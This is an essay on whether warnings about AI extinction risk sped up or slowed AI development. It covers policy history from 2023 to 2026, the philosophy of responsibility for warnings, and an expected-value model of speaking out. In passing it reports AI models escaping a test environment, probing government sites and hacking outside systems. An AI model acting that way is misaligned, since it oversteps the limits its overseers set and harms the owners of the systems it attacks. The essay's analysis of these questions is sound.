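The first prominent demand to slow AI was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. Its signers, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wrote that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", according to the text reproduced by Longterm Wiki.

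No leading laboratory agreed to the pause requested in the 2023 open letter. In April Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as the company's existing plan and criticised the letter. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini. The letter had more effect on politicians. Within weeks, members of the European Parliament negotiating the EU's AI Act responded that they shared some of the signers' concerns and called for an international summit.

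In May, laboratory heads and others signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They asked for no specific action, so the statement was easy to sign and committed nobody to anything. But it made the fear of extinction respectable, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the statement very carefully. A week later he announced that Britain would host a summit.

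Critics complained that talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. In the best test of this complaint, experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, participants who read headlines about extinction became no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and those harms still concerned them more than catastrophe did. But participants read the headlines only once, so the experiments can't show how years of coverage affect newspapers or legislators, whose limited time may force them to choose between issues.

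People can also worry about AI without supporting a law to restrict it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, reported that 64% of people in a poll it commissioned agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it, while 5% supported the status quo. The poll can't show how many of the 64% would have agreed without hearing a warning. An experiment could test this by showing a warning to only some participants, then asking all of them about a specific law. The studies by Hoes and Gilardi and by Hou and colleagues mainly measured fear and beliefs about AI.

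### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Sunak's summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test advanced models, and other countries followed.

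Governments would probably have done something about AI that year anyway, because of ChatGPT. In April, before the extinction statement, Sunak announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. But without the warnings, a summit on AI would probably not have concentrated on catastrophe, because copyright, jobs and discrimination were more familiar subjects.

The AI safety institutes have done useful work, but they need the companies' consent to examine models before release, and they can't block a release. They have also been vulnerable to politics. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Trump also revoked an order by President Biden that had required companies to report the training of very large models and share their safety test results with the government.

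### Promises and laws

After the 2023 warnings, the leading companies published voluntary safety policies that commit them to test for dangerous abilities and add precautions as models pass certain thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so competition could weaken these commitments when they matter most. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

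| Measure | Main requirements | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | Tests for dangerous abilities, and precautions to match | The company answers to itself and can rewrite the policy |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside evaluators, independent board oversight | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | A published safety framework that the company must follow, and reports of serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
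| European Union's AI Act, rules for the largest models | Assessment and reduction of serious risks, and reports of serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but it can't stop anyone from training one elsewhere. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, mostly to deal with ordinary harms, and lawmakers added the rules for the largest models after ChatGPT was released.

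California's law, SB 53, owes more to the warnings. It grew out of a stricter bill by the same sponsor, Scott Wiener, that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported that bill, OpenAI and Google opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York passed the RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with European rules and company policies, and finds broad agreement on their outline but continuing disputes over definitions and scope.

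Even the lead lawmakers behind three of the strongest state AI laws don't think the laws are enough. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, they urged the laboratories to slow down together, writing that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe.

A company's warning helped to produce a bill in Congress. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that this announcement moved Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to support a frontier safety bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The trade-off was that the bill would override state laws. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan released an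 updated bill in November that sets a federal minimum. Congress had passed neither bill by early December.

### The calls of 2026

The 2026 warnings came from people building the technology. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the employees' letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,224 people had signed by the next day. The signers wanted tools for slowing AI in the future but, unlike those in 2023, did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

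By one count on the day of publication, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Nate Soares, who leads Yudkowsky's institute, called the letter "softpedaling". He compared AI to a bridge whose engineers disagreed over whether its chance of collapse was 2–20% or more than 90%, and said officials would close such a bridge at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought the vagueness was deliberate and right, because fewer people would have signed a stronger letter.

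Amodei went further on 12 September, proposing that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like that of employees, that democratic governments and industry agree on how to control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its limits on chip sales. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in backing him within nine hours, though Hassabis said the details needed work. However, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them.

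Two weeks later, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". Amodei said it was only a start. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Like the talks with China, the accord followed the attack on Hugging Face as well as the warnings, so it can't be credited to the warnings alone.

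On 30 November Amodei proposed principles for a law. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that people can build it safely. Under these principles, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, companies would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell. A government agency could block a training run as well as a release, which Parekh considers close to a licence to train. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait of its own.

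Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also claims it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

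David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, thinks the executives are after regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to control it to its own advantage, often by making them too expensive for smaller competitors. On 12 September he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports that he told CBS News the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

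Sacks's most specific objection is to a proposal to apply safety rules to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), leading models use about a hundred times as much, so the rules would also burden smaller developers. This criticism is fair, and a higher threshold would answer it. Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue when a product harms them. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the European Union has already chosen strict liability, with rules that start on 9 December 2026. But nobody can sue after an extinction, and the damages for a lesser catastrophe could exceed what a company could pay.

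Some supporters of regulation are suspicious of Amodei too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't think Anthropic should set the pace when it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei admits that his strategy of setting a good example works best when Anthropic leads, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

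Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, Axios reports. In that respect, the companies' lobbying fits poorly with the charge that they want regulation to crush their rivals, because a company that expected audit rules to do so should have welcomed them. The lobbying is a better reason to doubt that OpenAI wants binding rules at all.

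### Whether development has slowed

AI development has not slowed. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a generational leap, and on the day of the White House accord it unveiled more products that can act on their own. Hashim and colleagues wrote in November that AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's development, and that by some estimates an AI might train a more powerful successor without human help as soon as the following summer. Amodei, the chief executive who has most prominently asked for a slower pace, wrote that month that everything was happening faster.

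*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after a model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents probed government sites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The US government also suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for weeks and delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

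Incidents and worrying test results prompted these delays more directly than any essay or open letter. The warnings may still have mattered, because a company that had never heard that an AI might escape human control could have treated the same events as ordinary security bugs, fixed them and carried on. But the delays lasted weeks, which is short compared with the time safety researchers say they need.

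### The lawsuit that quotes the warnings

Opponents of AI have begun to use the executives' warnings against them in court. On 12 November 2026, several nonprofit groups, including the consumer advocates Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the groups are asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. The groups cite company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

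Those statements are useful evidence, because a company can't easily claim it didn't foresee a danger its chief executive has described in public. But foreseeing a danger doesn't by itself make a business practice unlawful, and a judge may hesitate to halt an industry that Congress has chosen not to stop. If the groups win, warnings will have slowed AI more directly than any law has so far. Executives could also learn from the case to say less about the dangers, although the groups also sued Meta, whose leaders have said much less about extinction than their rivals have.

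## Who is responsible when a warning moves others to build

The nonprofit groups that sued the AI companies want to hold the companies responsible for what they build. Critics of the warnings, such as Landau-Taylor, also blame people who spread the idea that AI could be overwhelmingly powerful, including people who never built any. Suppose a scholar's true warning does lead a reader to start a dangerous laboratory that the reader would not otherwise have started. The reader still chose to start it, so it isn't obvious that the scholar shares the blame.

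### A free choice in between

Lawyers face this question whenever one person's act gives another the chance to do harm. The Oxford legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known answer in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes their rule that a "free, deliberate and informed" act by a second person normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. The rule applies when the two are not acting together and the second person intends the harm or recklessly risks it. Philosophers call the second person's free choice intervening agency.

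Dray (1986), in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, explains that people trace a harm back to a voluntary act but are reluctant to trace it further. If a man knows a hurricane is coming and deliberately weakens his neighbour's roof, people will say that he, not the hurricane, caused the collapse. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a breeze that spreads a forest fire is part of the circumstances, but a second person who pours petrol on the flames has intervened.

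Honoré thought people need some limit on how far responsibility for an outcome spreads if they are to see their lives as their own. Without one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a student who passes an exam would have to share the success equally with every parent, teacher and doctor who made it possible. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's founders can't take credit for ChatGPT while blaming Yudkowsky for the race.

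A warning can make the later choice to build an informed one. A founder who goes ahead after reading that AI may kill everyone knows the danger because of the warner. Karnofsky's friend, who took in only the part about AI's power, knew less. A warner who explains only the power therefore bears more responsibility than one who also explains the danger. This reasoning fits founders imperfectly, because most of them don't intend harm. Whether they are reckless depends on how good their reasons are for thinking they can control what they build.

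The philosopher Alan Gewirth held a stricter view. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Principle of Intervening Action* illustrates it with a wife who discovers her husband's affair and kills his lover. On Gewirth's view, she alone is responsible for the killing, although her husband's conduct provoked it. A friend who had told her about the affair would be like someone who warns about AI. Most people wouldn't blame the friend, but they might if the friend knew she had been threatening murder.

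### When the first person shares the blame

English courts have applied Hart and Honoré's rule unevenly, according to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on criminal law. In 2007 Britain's highest court relied on it to clear a man who had supplied drugs to a user who injected them himself and died. The judges reasoned that the user was an informed adult who had made his own decision, although he was an addict craving his next dose. Yet a gunman who uses a hostage as a shield can be responsible if a police officer shoots back and kills the hostage, even though the officer chose to fire.

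The article favours the approach of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought one person could cause another's voluntary act. If a slight push is enough to make someone act, their own character explains most of what follows, but if it takes an enormous push, whoever gave it is partly responsible. Feinberg also thought that the more predictable a reaction is, the less it excuses the person who prompted it.

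A warning usually has only a slight influence on what people do. Very few of the people who read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* founded an AI laboratory, so Altman's own ambitions explain more of what he did in 2015 than the book does. But over time it became easier to foresee that someone would react as he did. According to Landau-Taylor, leaders of the movement already thought this plausible in 2013, and Altman's thanks to Yudkowsky in 2023 made it hard to overlook. On Feinberg's view, people who warn today have less excuse if someone else founds a laboratory. They are also less likely to have caused it, because nearly everyone who might found one has already heard the argument.

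Someone who invites others to start a dangerous project can't excuse themselves by saying that the others chose freely. Einstein asked Roosevelt to help speed up the work on uranium, and Aschenbrenner urged the United States to reach superintelligence first. The philosopher Olle Blomberg compares a man who shoots his victim with one who intentionally gets someone else to freely choose to shoot. He considers the second man fully blameworthy, and presumably the person who fires is too. Blame is therefore not a fixed amount divided among the people involved.

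Responsibility may depend on whether someone helped others to build, as well as on whether they invited them to. Bazargan-Forward distinguishes motivating people, by drawing their attention to a reason to act, from enabling them, by giving them means they lacked. A warning motivates people to build, whereas Tallinn's money helped to enable them. Bazargan-Forward suspects that the difference matters morally but leaves the question open.

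Bazargan-Forward is more interested in what the second person owes the first. In his main example, an employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The vandal wrongs the property's owners, and also wrongs the employee by using his mistake for an end he rejects and making him liable for the damage. Yudkowsky could make a similar complaint about OpenAI. But Bazargan-Forward assumes the first person did something wrong, and publishing a true warning ordinarily isn't wrong.

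### Negative responsibility

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that leads to the best outcome, whether or not that outcome comes about through someone else's choices. They therefore reject the idea that a later choice shifts responsibility. On their view, if the scholar could foresee that publishing would lead to a worse world than keeping quiet, the scholar should have kept quiet, however freely the founder acted.

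The philosopher Bernard Williams criticised this view in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. He argued that if only outcomes matter, people are just as responsible for the harms they fail to prevent as for those they cause themselves. He called this implication negative responsibility.

Under negative responsibility, a scholar who stays silent is also responsible for any disaster that a warning would have averted. A consequentialist therefore can't assume silence is safer, and has to compare the results of both choices. Consequentialists can also judge an act wrong without blaming the person who did it. As Williams noted, someone can do the wrong thing, judged by its results, while acting as well as anyone could have with the same knowledge.

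Williams gave two examples. George, an unemployed chemist with small children, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job and advance the research faster. Jim, a botanist, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. Utilitarians, who measure outcomes by happiness, would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot.

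Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong for George and probably right for Jim, though not obviously so. He objected that utilitarians treat George's opposition to the weapons, around which he may have built his life, as one preference to weigh among many. What George must do then depends on other people's bad plans. Williams thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that to ignore this is an attack on a person's integrity.

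A scholar who keeps quiet because a reckless founder might be listening is in a similar position, since what the scholar says then depends on the founder's plans. That is a serious loss for someone whose life's work is finding and publishing the truth. Williams's argument offers less support to people who warn in order to prevent harm. Their deepest commitment is to preventing a catastrophe, so they can't stay true to it while ignoring whether their warnings make one more likely. With billions of lives at stake, their choice may also be more like Jim's than George's.

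### Four kinds of warner

Bostrom is the clearest case of a scholar whose warning others may have used. He published a long account of the danger and did not ask anyone to build AI. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, the founders who read him are responsible for their laboratories. Bostrom had already considered the risk of spreading a dangerous idea, since he had written about attention hazards three years earlier. But a writer can know that some reader might misuse a book without knowing that one probably will.

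A campaigner speaks to larger audiences and chooses the message for its effect, so bad effects are easier to foresee. Responsibility depends most on what the warning says. Someone who asks officials to ban superintelligence, and explains why no country could control it, is not responsible for a race in the same way as someone who tells them China may build it first.

Critics have also blamed campaigners for other people's violence. After an attack on the head of an AI company, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that the attack may have been a "foreseeable consequence" of raising the alarm before building a broad political movement. People in the AI safety movement condemned the attack. Feinberg's approach would not put much of the blame on campaigners, since almost everyone who hears their warnings is peaceful and the attacker's own character explains most of what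 happened. It would put more blame on anyone who had called for violence.

Employees who resign have to answer for both their work and their resignation. Jacob Coxon's research at OpenAI and Anthropic was his own choice, although he was one of many people doing it. His resignation resembles George's refusal and is open to the same objection, that a less worried researcher may take the job.

Coxon's warning is easier to defend because an insider knows things the public can't find out. An employee who published a laboratory's methods would enable rivals, in Bazargan-Forward's sense, as well as inform the public, but Coxon's prediction of superhuman hacking systems gave competitors little they could use.

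A company that warns about AI and then builds it can use the argument from intervening agency only for what others do after hearing the warning. If a rival starts a laboratory because of something Amodei wrote, the rival chose to do so. But Anthropic's own leaders decide to build its models, and they do so deliberately and with better information about the danger than almost anyone. Hart and Honoré would not look for earlier causes behind a decision like that. For the same reason, Altman can't pass responsibility for OpenAI back to Yudkowsky.

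The companies' usual defence is that somebody worse would build AI if they didn't. The older chemist makes the same argument to George in Bernard Williams's example. It is a claim about consequences and doesn't depend on intervening agency.

Executives may also say that competition leaves them no choice. Dray notes that an act under threat doesn't count as fully voluntary, but that judging a threat means judging how important the threatened interests are. Being threatened with a gun excuses more than being frowned at. Losing market share is a poor excuse for risking lives. The fear that a careless rival will kill everyone is a much better one, but executives who invoke it still have alternatives, including pressing for binding limits on everyone. Williams wrote that if Jim refused, and the captain then claimed that Jim had left him no alternative, the captain would be lying, like most people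 who use the phrase.

### Keeping people ignorant

A person who stays silent to avoid these responsibilities may still be at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists failing to warn or inform others among the possible grounds of legal responsibility. An employee who has seen evidence of danger would have less excuse for staying silent than a stranger who had only guessed at it.

People who keep others ignorant for their own good usually want to spare them distress or a foolish decision. Silence about AI danger would instead be aimed at a few founders and officials. Most people would do nothing dangerous with the warning, but they would lose the information because of what those few might do.

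Without public warnings, people would lose the chance to consent to the risk. Airline passengers accept a small risk of a crash because they know about it and want to travel, but nobody can agree to a risk they have never heard of. People would also lose some chance to protect themselves, though this matters less for AI than for a rotten footbridge. A walker who hears about the bridge can take another route, but no individual can avoid a superintelligence. Warnings about smaller disasters are more useful for self-protection. If a hospital learns that AI can find old security flaws, for example, it can repair its computers.

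The political loss is greater, because voters can't demand a law against a danger they don't know about. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that most ordinary people and policymakers have not heard about the risk of extinction or what it would take to prevent superintelligence. He designed a campaign to inform them, so he has an interest in making this claim. If he is right, their ignorance helps explain why governments have done so little.

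Silence would help only if it kept the idea from the people likely to act on it. That might have been possible in the early years, but the heads of the leading laboratories have long known the arguments. If scholars and campaigners stopped talking now, many voters would not know about a danger that the builders already know about.

Withholding a method is easier to justify than withholding knowledge of a danger. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker first and the public later, once a repair is ready. The people who can fix the flaw know about it from the start, and the secrecy is temporary. Someone who hides the danger of AI from everyone can claim neither advantage.

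People who learn that a danger was hidden from them may stop trusting whoever hid it. In the early 1990s, British ministers assured the public that beef was safe while BSE, or mad cow disease, was spreading among cattle. In March 1996, the government announced that people had probably caught the disease. The public inquiry under Lord Phillips found in 2000 that ministers had not lied, because they believed the risk was remote, but that they had been too anxious to prevent alarm. People felt betrayed and trusted official statements about risk less afterwards. If AI researchers hid their fears and the public found out, people might not believe a later, urgent warning about a specific system.

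### Candour and emphasis

Many people who fear AI tell officials only the part of the danger they expect officials to accept. In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who want to stop the development of AGI, attacked this habit in their essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably lead people to believe false things is lying, whatever your intentions.

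Leahy and Alfour mainly criticised support for responsible scaling policies, the companies' voluntary safety policies. They believed many supporters privately thought that, in a saner world, all progress towards AGI would stop. Because these people didn't say so, politicians and investors told Leahy and Alfour that theirs was a minority view. Each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for the next one to speak.

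In the essay, Leahy and Alfour also argue that you should be honest even if you think honesty raises the chance of doom. This seems to be a rule that holds whatever the consequences, but they defend it mostly by its consequences. They argue that political manoeuvring has more unintended effects than people expect, and that others copy leaders who mislead. Someone convinced that a particular warning would speed up AI could accept both points and still think that warning an exception.

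In a sequel, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour counts as a lie anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks, including omissions and accidents. He accepts that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is. A warner who keeps quiet because dangerous founders are listening might claim the same excuse. But lying to the murderer protects the friend and deceives no one else, while silence about AI also leaves the potential victims uninformed.

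Alfour's definition is too broad to settle whether an omission is wrong. One reader of the first essay pointed out that in any conversation people leave out nearly everything they believe, and nobody expects a stranger to mention taking iron supplements. Another observed that campaigners can call for fewer nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better. Choosing what to emphasise is lying only if it leaves listeners with a false belief about something that matters to them.

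Leahy and Alfour may also have misjudged what some of their targets believed. Paul Christiano, whom they accused of conspicuous silence, replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views, and that he often said the risk would be lower if people could agree to build AI later and more slowly. One reader gave rough guesses of the chance of doom: 35% as things stood, 25% if the American president ordered a pause in building larger models, 5% with a good regulator, and 3% with a long international halt to all AI progress, including chip production. Someone with those beliefs could sincerely promote regulation, since it would reduce the risk almost as much as the halt and would be easier to get.

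The defence is weaker when someone asks directly. At a Senate hearing, Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, how great a risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said that he didn't know and that the question was really difficult, then talked about tests, audits and control of computing power. One reader thought this didn't reflect Matheny's real beliefs, but that was a guess. Another thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie.

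A harder case is the adviser who warns officials that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, but privately worries more that AI will take control from humans. A reader who had interviewed people working on AI policy thought this was common. The adviser believes in both dangers and has chosen the one that officials will take seriously, so the warning isn't a lie. But officials might reasonably assume that it describes what worries the adviser most.

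Many interviewees also worried that newcomers could discredit a good proposal through clumsy meetings with congressional staff before more experienced groups brought it forward. The reader thought this danger was real, but suspected that it also pressured everyone to sound alike. A single adviser who stresses biological weapons does little harm to public understanding, but if nearly all advisers do so and discourage others from saying more, officials may never learn how many advisers fear something worse.

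## Weighing possible acceleration against the good of warning

A person who shares all their fears about AI with officials may make a catastrophe more likely if some of those officials respond by hurrying to build it. Anyone who warns to prevent harm therefore has to weigh the harm a warning might prevent against the harm it might do by speeding up AI.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a warning would bring dangerous AI forward by t years. Each lost year adds s percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, because researchers and governments have less time to prepare. The warning also has a probability p of prompting a measure, such as a law or a treaty, that cuts the chance of catastrophe by c points. It lowers the overall risk if

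p × c > s × t

In an invented example, a warning brings AI forward by 0.02 years, or about a week, and each lost year adds 2 percentage points of risk. The warning also has a 1% chance of prompting a measure that cuts the risk by 5 points. It lowers expected risk by 0.05 points and raises it by 0.04, so it helps on balance. If it brought AI forward by two weeks, it would raise expected risk by 0.08 points and do more harm than good. Changing the other guesses can also reverse the result or make it clearer.

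| Version of the example | Expected gain (points) | Expected loss (points) | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.04 | Lower |
| AI arrives two weeks sooner, not one | 0.05 | 0.08 | Higher |
| A lost year adds 1 point, not 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Lower |
| The chance of prompting the measure is 0.5%, not 1% | 0.025 | 0.04 | Higher |
| The measure cuts the risk by 20 points, not 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | Lower |

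Even a 0.01 percentage point change in the chance that eight billion people die changes the expected number of deaths by 800,000, so a warner can't dismiss either side of the inequality as too small to matter.

The guesses would have to be very precise. In the original example, the warning helps if it speeds up AI by less than about nine days and does harm if it speeds it up by more. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay by Paul Christiano, estimates of how much ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of AGI ranged from one to sixteen weeks. The effect of a single essay or speech would be much harder to trace.

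The inequality also omits the extra risk from a warning that creates a new rival, which can make every laboratory less careful even if AI arrives no sooner. That risk belongs on the right-hand side. The term c on the left could also be negative, because a frightened government might pass a bad law.

### What a lost year costs

Economists have tried to estimate something close to s. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories face a 75% chance of catastrophe. At that pace, one more month of delay would lower the chance by about 2 percentage points, whereas the invented example assumed a 2-point change for a whole year. At Gan's rate, bringing AI forward by a week would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 0.5 points, ten times the expected gain from the warning.

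However, Gan's figure describes the final sprint, after AI has automated machine learning engineering, and three quarters of the danger in his scenario falls in the last three months. The figure also depends on how much safety researchers achieve with the extra time. If they achieved nothing, delay would raise the risk, because people would live with dangerous systems for longer. Then s would be negative, and the possibility of speeding up AI would be no objection to warning about it.

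Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, concedes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Dario Amodei argues that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism but not a number a regulator can rely on.

A warner can sometimes do without s. Many warnings are meant to win more time, and if a year is worth the same whether a warning gains or loses it, a delay of D years cuts the risk by s × D points. Then s appears on both sides of the inequality and, provided it is positive, cancels out:

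p × D > t

In the original example, a cut of 5 points corresponds to a delay of two and a half years. A 1% chance of such a delay gives an expected delay of about nine days, which is more than the week lost to the warning.

The possible length of the delay depends on who acts. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans by how much political will they need and how much time they would leave for safety work. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, and the US government might secure one to three. A leading company might have only its lead of two to nine months over its rivals. A warning that brings AI forward by a week breaks even if it has a 0.2% chance of gaining ten years, a 1% chance of gaining two years, or a 4% chance of gaining six months. A small chance of an international agreement can therefore justify a warning even when a much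 larger chance of a company's promise would not.

But some years are probably more useful for reducing the risk than others. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought bringing something like ChatGPT forward by a week did no major harm, because few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018. He expected most of the useful safety work to come later, once researchers could study systems that were close to being dangerous.

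If Christiano is right, a warning that speeds up AI development by a week does less harm early on than in the last year before dangerous AI, when many more people could be studying the systems that matter. He was defending his own research, so he had a reason to play down the harm, but his point about timing doesn't depend on how much he sped things up.

### The price of waiting

So far the calculation has treated extra time as pure gain. Bostrom (2026) objects in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

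In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If launching it immediately carries a risk x of killing everyone, the average becomes (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. In a second model, the risk falls while people wait, and the best delay is usually a few years at most. The best delay is longest when safety research advances fairly slowly, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting gains little if there is hardly any.

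Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Someone who counts those generations would accept much longer delays in AI development, because extinction would prevent all of them from ever living. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in the present circumstances.

Even so, a warner who cares about people alive today should count the deaths that would occur during a delay. About 62 million people, or roughly 0.8% of humanity, would die in a year. If a superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost. The original example assumed 2 points, so acceleration would still be harmful overall, but less so. The benefit of a law that delays AI would shrink for the same reason.

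Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In many versions of his model, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. On that view, a warning that wins a long pause now would be worth less than one that persuades governments to prepare for the short pause later. But developers would have to agree to stop when they were closest to the rewards.

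### Early warnings and later ones

A new warning about AI danger would probably accelerate the race much less than the first ones did, so whether those did more good than harm doesn't settle whether to give another. When DeepMind was looking for its first investors, a persuasive argument that AGI was possible and enormously important could change what a founder or an investor did. The heads of the leading companies now know the arguments, and another essay on extinction would tell them almost nothing new.

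The risk that warnings speed up the race isn't zero, because governments are still deciding how hard to compete. One supporter of a pause, writing online, thought the early warnings had done no net harm compared with silence, since they had created a field of safety research. But the writer gave campaigning among politicians about a 50:50 chance of doing net good, reasoning that most governments have more power to make things worse than to make them better. A reader replied that the companies already had enough money and talent to end the world, and that governments entering the race might slow it by dividing up the researchers and chips. The writer answered that attention to AI could still grow, and that adding to it could matter.

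While t has shrunk, s has probably grown, because dangerous AI is closer and more people are working on how to control it. If another warning brought AI forward by about 18 hours, a tenth as much as in the original example, it would still help as long as a lost year added less than 25 points of risk. Gan's rate for the final sprint comes to almost exactly 25 points over a year, so even a very small acceleration might matter if it came at the very end.

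Repetition also affects p. Officials who have heard a warning many times may stop listening, or may need to hear it from many people before they act. But a new warning can now support a particular bill or negotiation, whereas in 2014 nobody was drafting a law on superintelligence.

### Acting when nobody knows

Nobody can measure well how much a warning speeds up the race or how much good it does, so a warner may not know whether speaking would raise or lower the risk. Some people think this uncertainty is a reason for restraint, because a warner can wait and speak later but cannot make an audience forget a warning. The unilateralist's curse is another reason to hesitate. When several people could each act alone, the one who most overestimates the act's value is the most likely to go ahead.

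The value of waiting depends on what the warner could learn. Suppose a warning is equally likely to cut the risk by 0.03 points or to raise it by 0.02. Giving it now would cut the risk by 0.005 points on average. If the warner could wait, find out which was true, and speak only in the good case, the average cut would be 0.015 points. Waiting would then be better as long as a late warning kept more than a third of its value.

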